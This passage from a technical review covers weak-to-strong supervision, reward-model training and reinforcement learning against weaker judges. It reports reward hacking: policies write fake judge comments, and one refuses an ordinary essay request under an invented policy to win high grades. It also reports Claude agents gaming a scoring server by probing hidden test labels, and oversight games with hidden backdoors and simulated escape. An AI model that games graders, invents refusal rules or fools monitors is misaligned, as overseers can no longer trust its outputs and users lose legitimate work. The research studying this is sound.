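|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 42% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a right one, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If the penalty is twice that value, it is best to stop after one. In experiments with real programs, when the penalty was four times that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted.

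This argument assumes that a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Otherwise, another attempt can turn a failure into a success and can't make the result worse. The assumption often holds for a human supervisor, because an accepted program with a hidden bug may go into use. The decline was much more gradual for some model families, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify.

### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

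A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many answers to generate and how carefully to check them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small pilot on tasks whose correct answers the developer knows. It estimates how difficult the tasks are and how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, then predicts how well each possible plan would do. In tests on existing data from mathematics, science and programming, its plans came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

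On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an agent solved 32.5% of them with one attempt at each. Filtering its patches with a verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Filtering helped when the agent had more attempts.

Asking more judges can also fail, because a majority vote helps only if it raises t/f, the factor by which the verifier improves the odds. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised success by 4.8 points with 64 samples. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports gains from repeated evaluation, finer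 scores and separate criteria when choosing among long attempts by agents.

SPLIT is hard to apply to true weak supervision because the pilot needs correct answers. A developer could run the pilot on easier problems, but judges' error rates change with difficulty. When Iyengar used one average error rate for all GPQA problems, SPLIT predicted at least twice the actual gain from extra judge calls. SPLIT also assumes that a model's attempts at the same problem are independent, so it may overestimate the benefit of large numbers of similar answers.

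If no good verifier is available, it may be better to use the compute to train the model on related problems. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), a model invents easier versions of the programming problem it has to solve, and writes reference programs that supply the answers. It then trains on these problems with reinforcement learning, so this method does change the weights. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested it with verifiers ranging from one that accepted everything to one that was always right. It beat rejection sampling, majority voting and prompt optimization at every level of verifier quality, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker. It didn't help when the original model had almost no chance of solving the target problem.

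## Training a reward model on weak preference labels

A reward model must learn to score responses before a policy can train against it. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. When a weak model supplied the labels in the original experiment, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Later studies have reported much better results, but few of them then optimized a policy against the reward model.

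### From comparisons to scores

A label identifies the better response but not how much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects labels to scores. If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that A is better is:

p = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimizes:

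loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

A weak supervisor usually supplies a probability instead of a firm label. If it gives A a probability q of being better, the loss becomes:

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

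This loss is lowest when p equals q. If the student gives A a 90% chance (a lead of 2.2 points) and the supervisor gives it 70%, training pulls the student's lead down to 0.85, even though both models rank A higher.

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy can be misleading, because in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, which may be very different from those in a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with reinforcement learning results by training the same 8B policy against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came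 from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. A high PGR on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show that the reward model will work in reinforcement learning.

### When the preferences come from another dataset

Even without reinforcement learning, a reward model may have to judge unfamiliar kinds of responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, the researchers trained the usual weak supervisor, strong student and strong ceiling. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in the same category. They ran the experiment with 1B and 8B Llama models, and again with 1.7B and 8B Qwen models.

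These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The last row is for comparison and uses a different model in each column:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Strong student | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Strong ceiling | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels from the tested dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

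On Anthropic Helpful, the student did little better than guessing. It was 18.2 points below the model trained on that dataset, but weak supervision accounts for only 6.6 of those points. The other 11.7 are the gap between two models trained on correct labels, so they come from the change of dataset. Across all 24 transfer tests, the average shortfall was 6.4 points, of which weak labels accounted for 1.15.

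Weak-to-strong gains generally carried over to other datasets, despite the paper's title. With plain training, the students beat their supervisors on the original dataset in 9 of 12 cases, by an average of 1.2 points, and on the other datasets in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 2.4 points. But the gain on one dataset did not reliably predict the gain on another. For example, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

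The datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. The paper's proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal activations drift from those of the pretrained model. It reduced the average loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but most of the shortfall remained because it came from the change of dataset. In a small test, reward models trained with ANCHOR picked the best of four responses 49.9% of the time, compared with 47.6% after plain training.

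PGR is a poor measure for some of these experiments. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the Qwen supervisor and ceiling differed by 0.08 points, or about one test pair out of 1,222. The student beat the supervisor by 0.8 points, which gives a PGR of about 1,000%.

The supervisor can also face unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a 0.5B model on helpfulness preferences and had it label harmlessness pairs for a 7B student. PGR was about 22%, almost the same as the 23% with a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the student had three times as many training pairs with the helpfulness-trained supervisor, which may have hidden some of the effect of the unfamiliar data. In image classification, students did worse than their supervisors for 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

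Average accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the student gets wrong. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for errors where the strong model was confident and the weak model was unsure, since the supervisor is unlikely to catch these. They counted cases where the strong model gave the better response less than a 25% chance and the weak model gave it between 25% and 75%. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the strong model's errors. The highest share came from training both models with reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the same method gave only 7.3% on another dataset.

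Osooli and colleagues call these cases deception, although they measured only confidence. They suggest using the spread of the strong model's confidence scores as an early warning, because it correlated strongly with these errors. Some of that correlation is built in, since a model whose confidence always stays near 50% can't make a confident error.

### How Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97

In the project by Wen and colleagues, the weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. A server graded the agents'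 predictions and returned a PGR.

The report explains five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. One of the five, EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It treats the supervisor's label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion:

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. Its answers give a starting probability for each pair.
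2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of pairs. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, how strong and stable the strong model's opinion is, and whether the two agree. The method chooses the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, so it needs no correct ones.
3. Combine the starting probability and the supervisor's label with Bayes' rule.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to repeat the estimate, and go through this cycle twice.

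Suppose the strong model starts with an 80% probability that A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. The estimated error rates imply that the supervisor chooses B 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The strong model therefore trains toward A, against the supervisor's label. If it had started at 50%, the result would have been 30%, and it would have trained toward the supervisor's choice. The method can correct a wrong label only when the strong model already favors the better response.

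This dependence may explain why EM posterior made little difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy on helpfulness preferences rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers had it answer A or B immediately, without reasoning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one. The full report identifies it as EM posterior, so the trial provides no evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

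The researchers also applied two methods from the chat preference task to math and code, adjusting only their settings. The best one reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on code. All three tasks were binary classification. The student chose the better chat response or judged whether a math solution or a program was correct, and never had to write a solution itself.

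The agents also gamed the scoring. They selected lucky random seeds, and they worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even without cheating they were choosing methods by their test scores, which probably inflated the 0.97. The math and code results are better evidence that the best method works, because the agents had not developed it on those tasks. In a later project on automated alignment research, Anthropic used a model to check about 1,600 agent transcripts and found cheating attempts in 39.

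### Labels from a 125-million-parameter model

Very small models can sometimes supply useful preference labels without elaborate correction. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained OPT-125M (125 million parameters) on half of a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had it label the other half, then trained larger models on either its labels or the original human labels.

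They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces each response's score with:

score = β × [log(probability under the policy) − log(probability under the starting model)]

Minimizing the loss makes the policy favor preferred responses over rejected ones more strongly than the starting model did. The parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model.

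To evaluate the trained models, Tao and Li had a separate 7B reward model score their responses. They call its score the gold reward, though it is another learned estimate of quality. A 1.3B student received these average scores:

| Source of labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, given only a prompt | 4.52 |

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. When Tao and Li instead flipped human labels at random to get the same rate of agreement, the student scored 3.91. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people about responses of similar quality, where a wrong label does little damage, while random flips also reversed labels on pairs with a clear difference. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors are relatively harmless.

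In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose as a further explanation that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. They trained an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's responses over a 1.5B model's, with no judge to check which was better. Across 11 benchmarks, it matched a model trained from the same starting point on much larger models' responses, with labels from GPT-4o. In a related test on weak responses, fine-tuning an 8B Llama model on just the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

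Learning from differences can also push a model far past both responses in a pair. In another of Geng and colleagues' tests, a model wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response before training. After DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81. If a weak labeler slightly favors some irrelevant feature, DPO could exaggerate that preference in the same way.

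Tao and Li's evaluation could detect a large drop in general response quality, as it did with the randomly flipped labels, but it is weaker evidence that OPT-125M's labels were better than human ones. Across five splits of the data, the 1.3B student averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels, but the results varied too much to establish such a small difference. GPT-4 also compared the models and rated them about even, but on only 100 prompts, so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points.

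The scores also can't reveal errors that the labeler and the scoring model share. Tao and Li repeated the evaluation with two other reward models and got similar results, but learned reward models can have the same biases. None of them checked responses against known facts. In one example, both OPT-125M and the scoring model preferred an answer suggesting that heavier people may have a lower tolerance for alcohol, which is generally backwards. (The other answer was wrong too.)

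Burns and colleagues found that weak labels leave a large gap in reward modeling, which they measured by how well a student predicts human choices. Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to this finding, but they measured the quality of the responses the student writes. A model trained on human labels can be better at predicting human choices, including careless ones, without writing better responses.

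The experiment also gave the students little opportunity to exploit the labeler's errors, because OPT-125M never graded anything they wrote.

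## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

When a weaker judge grades everything a policy writes, the judge's mistakes can affect what the policy learns to write. In several experiments, the policy first improved and then learned to fool the judge, but in others, policies learned well from rewards that were often wrong.

### One run from start to finish

The judge-only run by Kenton and colleagues is close to the original weak-to-strong design. The policy is a supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. Half of the competition-style math problems are for training and half for validation. The judge sees the policy's written solution but not the private reasoning that precedes it. The reward is the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accept the final answer, but a solution in the wrong format gets a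 negative reward. The researchers use the answer key only to plot the accuracy of the policy and the judge.

The policy's accuracy on the validation problems first rises to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 66.7% for the judge. Policy accuracy then falls while the reward keeps rising, and the judge's verdicts correlate less and less with the truth.

The policy began to insert comments into its solutions as though the judge or a critic had written them. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights never changed.

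### Why a developer can't stop at the peak

A developer without an answer key can see the reward but not the accuracy, and the reward does not fall after accuracy peaks. The reward reflects how many answers the judge accepts, but not how many of those are wrong.

Reading the solutions would have exposed the fake comments. But a trick can spread while accuracy is still rising, so spotting one doesn't show that accuracy has peaked. A small set of problems with known answers, even one too small to train on, would be enough to choose a checkpoint. But even a small set may be unavailable for work that no one can grade reliably. The accuracy a run settles at is therefore more useful to a developer than its peak accuracy.

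### Weakening the judge further

Kenton and colleagues also ran the experiment with a judge that couldn't reason before its verdict and had to respond in under 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge sooner, with similar tricks such as the comment "The judge is convinced." The judge mostly echoed the policy's reasoning. Wang also found that weaker judges within a single model family were exploited faster. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, adding a critic and a rebuttal slowed the decline.

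Training against a weak judge can still improve accuracy, at least for a while. In another test, the prompt instructed the policy to give wrong final answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training against the standard judge raised it to about the usual peak. With the weakened judge, accuracy also rose before the policy began to exploit the judge, apparently because solving the problem was easier at first than defending a wrong answer.

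### Rubrics and partial credit

Many tasks have no single correct answer to check. For these, developers can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good response should meet. A model acting as verifier decides which criteria to credit:

reward = weight of credited criteria / total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and science questions with one of two verifiers. A panel of three stronger models graded the results but took no part in training. On medical responses, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. ("Weaker" refers to this agreement. GPT-4o-mini isn't necessarily less capable than the policy, so this isn't strictly a weak-to-strong experiment.)

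With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the medical criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous checkpoint. The share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so some exploitation remained.

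HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact step of the peak is unreliable. But wrongly credited criteria also became more common when the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with 14B and 32B policies.

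Both verifiers wrongly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right point. The mix of these errors was similar, but the weaker verifier made about seven times as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate the peak without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and then measured how probable those responses were with and without the rubric:

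gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of each run. The gap could give developers a stopping rule, but the rule depends on the policy writing good responses when it has the rubric. It would be harder to apply to math, where a list of criteria doesn't show the policy how to reach the right answer.

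A more accurate verifier also can't fix a poor rubric. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, so a rising score there doesn't show that the responses got better overall.

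### When the gold judge is fooled too

Using a stronger model to check a weaker one follows Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). In this design, a gold-standard model labels the data for a weaker reward model, a policy trains against the weaker model, and the gold-standard model scores the policy. Overoptimization occurs when the weaker model's reward keeps rising but the gold-standard score falls.

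Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, while others were also trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before grading.

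Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Most reached the top grade of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's grades fell. Larger judges, up to 14B, delayed this decline and let the gold judge's grades peak higher, but didn't prevent the decline. Neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

When models were trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising too. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't explain the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges, because the 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

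One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing a platform policy. It then marked the end of its response, added a note calling the refusal correct, and made up a policy that banned such essays. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold judge still gave these responses high grades after several changes to its instructions, including rules aimed at this trick.

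The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the 8B policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5.

When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the gold grades fell as usual. The small judges trained with that reasoning had probably also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool both. But judges can share weaknesses without this kind of training. Zhou found that wrong answers from a policy trained against a Qwen judge also became more convincing to other judges. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge.

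A gold judge is better at detecting failure than at confirming success. If its score falls while the training reward rises, the policy has probably exploited the training judge. If both scores rise, the responses may have improved, or the policy may be exploiting both judges. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Kenton and colleagues' accuracy curve avoids this problem because it comes from an answer key. Without a key, someone has to read a sample of the responses.

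### Learning from few, wrong or self-made rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the more encouraging results. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, without a weaker model as judge. They use "weak supervision" to mean a reward signal that is scarce, wrong or self-generated.

They first trained on just eight problems with correct rewards. They call the reward saturated once it reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. These are the results for training on math problems:

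| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on hard science questions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Llama quickly learned to answer the eight training problems but improved much less on new ones. The Qwen models took longer to reach their highest reward and got better at other problems along the way. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in reward before saturation suggests real learning and a fast one suggests memorization. The pattern isn't exact, since the Qwen model that saturated sooner gained slightly more on MATH-500. More training is unlikely to help once the reward has leveled off and test scores are flat.

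At the saturation step, training on eight problems had raised math scores to about the same level as training on 2,048. This suggests that training mostly brought out ability the models already had. Some of the gain may also be sharpening, because the scores come from answers sampled at temperature 1. *Checking the Checkers* gives another reason for caution about Qwen's scores on this benchmark. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. In another, the same model could complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of each, so it had probably seen them in pretraining.

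To test noisy rewards, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen still improved at math and science when 70% were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama got worse at math and science, and Qwen got worse at graph puzzles.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more pessimistic. They checked a dataset of supposedly wrong labels from earlier research and found that at least 16% were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, about the same score as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop across benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8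 points with 100%. So a small share of wrong labels does limited harm, as Rahman and colleagues found, but a model can improve a lot on a benchmark even when it isn't rewarded for correct answers.

Self-generated rewards were the least reliable. One version rewarded answers that matched the majority of the policy's own answers, which helped only the math-specialized models. A general Qwen model improved at science and then collapsed as it converged on a single output. Another version rewarded the policy's confidence, and every model collapsed.

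A majority vote can work better if the policy can't change it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained 7B and 8B models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They rewarded each model for giving the answer that most samples from its untrained version gave, and for abstaining where those samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. The vote was fixed before training began, so the policy couldn't increase its reward by making its answers agree. The runs were also short, at 120 steps.

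### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues compared the models that learned from weak rewards with those that didn't. They expected the failing models to produce less varied answers, but Llama, which failed to learn, produced more varied answers than Qwen, which learned.

Llama lacked faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that logically support the final answer. A language model graded the steps on math problems, and Llama's correct answers followed from them much less often than Qwen's did. A model that has memorized an answer can write almost anything before it and still get the reward, so training doesn't improve its method.

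To test whether better preparation before reinforcement learning would help, the researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning. They gave some versions extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, or with 70% of the labels wrong.

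Fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. Substantial gains with eight problems and with majority votes required this fine-tuning, and the extra pretraining made them larger. The best result with wrong labels required both the fine-tuning and the extra pretraining. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions gave only a modest gain with wrong labels and failed in the other two settings. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model didn't improve in any of the three settings.

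This is good evidence that preparation matters, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause. The traces also taught the model to write longer solutions and try other approaches, which could have helped on its own. The researchers kept only traces with correct final answers, so the successful method uses good supervision first and weak supervision afterwards. Developers can do this only if they have enough problems whose answers they can check.

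### Why policies tolerate noise but exploit tricks

These results fit with the failures described earlier, because a policy can learn the pattern in a judge's systematic mistakes, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn. *Checking the Checkers* uses J for the strength of the learning signal, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. This is the same as Zhou's discrimination measure. On average, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. If a verifier randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. The signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier but still favors right answers, and it disappears only when half the verdicts are reversed.

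In one study cited there, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although J was 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J was 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully explain the results.

A judge with systematic errors may start with a much higher J, but the policy can drive J close to zero by finding wrong answers that the judge accepts. This happened in some of the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues.

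Wrong labels like those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment fall between these cases. They match the model's own mistakes, so they aren't random, but each applies to only one question. Yue and Vance studied such errors using judges about the same size as the policies. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so the policies had mostly memorized these mistakes for individual questions.

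Errors spread further when they apply to many questions. Kenton and colleagues found that correct rewards rose much more on training problems than on validation problems, while a judge's rewards rose by more similar amounts on both. They suggest that a trick for convincing the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. This supports the earlier calculation, in which a rare trick outgrows correct answers because it applies to more prompts.

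A judge can also cause this kind of damage by rejecting right answers. One strict judge in Yue and Vance's experiments rejected 11 of a Llama policy's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former states whose capitals it had known. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused.

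To test the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The policy abstained on 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and on 90% when it rejected them all. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning because the policy could find another way to present a correct answer. Here, abstaining was easier because it always earned half the reward.

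Yue and Vance found the loss only by testing former capitals separately, because it didn't show in the policy's overall accuracy or abstention rate. Policies trained with random rejections refused about as many questions they could have answered, but those questions were spread across categories.

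## Predicting before training whether a judge will be exploited

Before training starts, at step 0, a developer already has both the policy and the judge. Using problems with known answers, the developer can measure how often the policy is right and which of its wrong answers the judge accepts. Several recent studies have tested whether these measurements predict exploitation.

### Two accounts of what matters

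One view is that the damage from exploiting a judge depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this idea. They had language models play four games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess:

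chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to the models' general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. For a Houdini with a general Elo 400 points above the Guard's, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape, 10.0% with backdoors, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. (These estimates allow for intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one.)

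Even in this account, the gap alone doesn't determine the outcome, because general ability improves play at different rates in different games and roles. The evidence is also indirect, because the Houdinis were only following a prompt and were never trained against the Guard.

The other account is that exploitation depends on how well the judge can tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' policy exploited a weakened judge sooner, but this result fits both accounts, because weakening a judge widens the gap between judge and policy and also makes the judge worse at telling answers apart.

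### Wang's 12 combinations

Separating the accounts requires different judges with similar gaps. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against frozen judges from several model families, running each of the 12 combinations two to four times.

Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer from the policy above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the table, onset is the typical step at which the fooled fraction passed 0.3, and the plateau is its average over steps 101–150:

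| Judge | Policy | AUC at step 0 | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
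| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

Judges with a higher AUC generally had a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the plateau and the capability gap was −0.30, which is not clearly different from zero. Neither measure clearly predicted the onset.

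Wang had also planned two comparisons in advance. In each, one judge had a larger lead over its policy than the other, so under the gap account its fooled fraction should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5, but it got there sooner both times. The 3B judge with the 0.5B policy had a larger lead than the 7B judge with the 1.5B policy, but reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90. The 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy had a larger lead than the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy, but took 19 steps, compared with 37.

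This is evidence against the gap account, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC rise and fall together, and 12 combinations were too few to separate their effects statistically.

The choice of judges is a more serious limitation for studying weak supervision. All but one were at least as large as the policy, and the exception, Qwen3-0.6B, solved almost as many problems as its policy. The experiment therefore barely tests the gap account, which concerns policies much more capable than their judges.

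AUC also predicts exploitation poorly across model families. Against the 1.5B policy, the Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B judges had almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more completely and in about half as many steps. Similarly, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers for mathematics were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed tests but more vulnerable to reward hacking.

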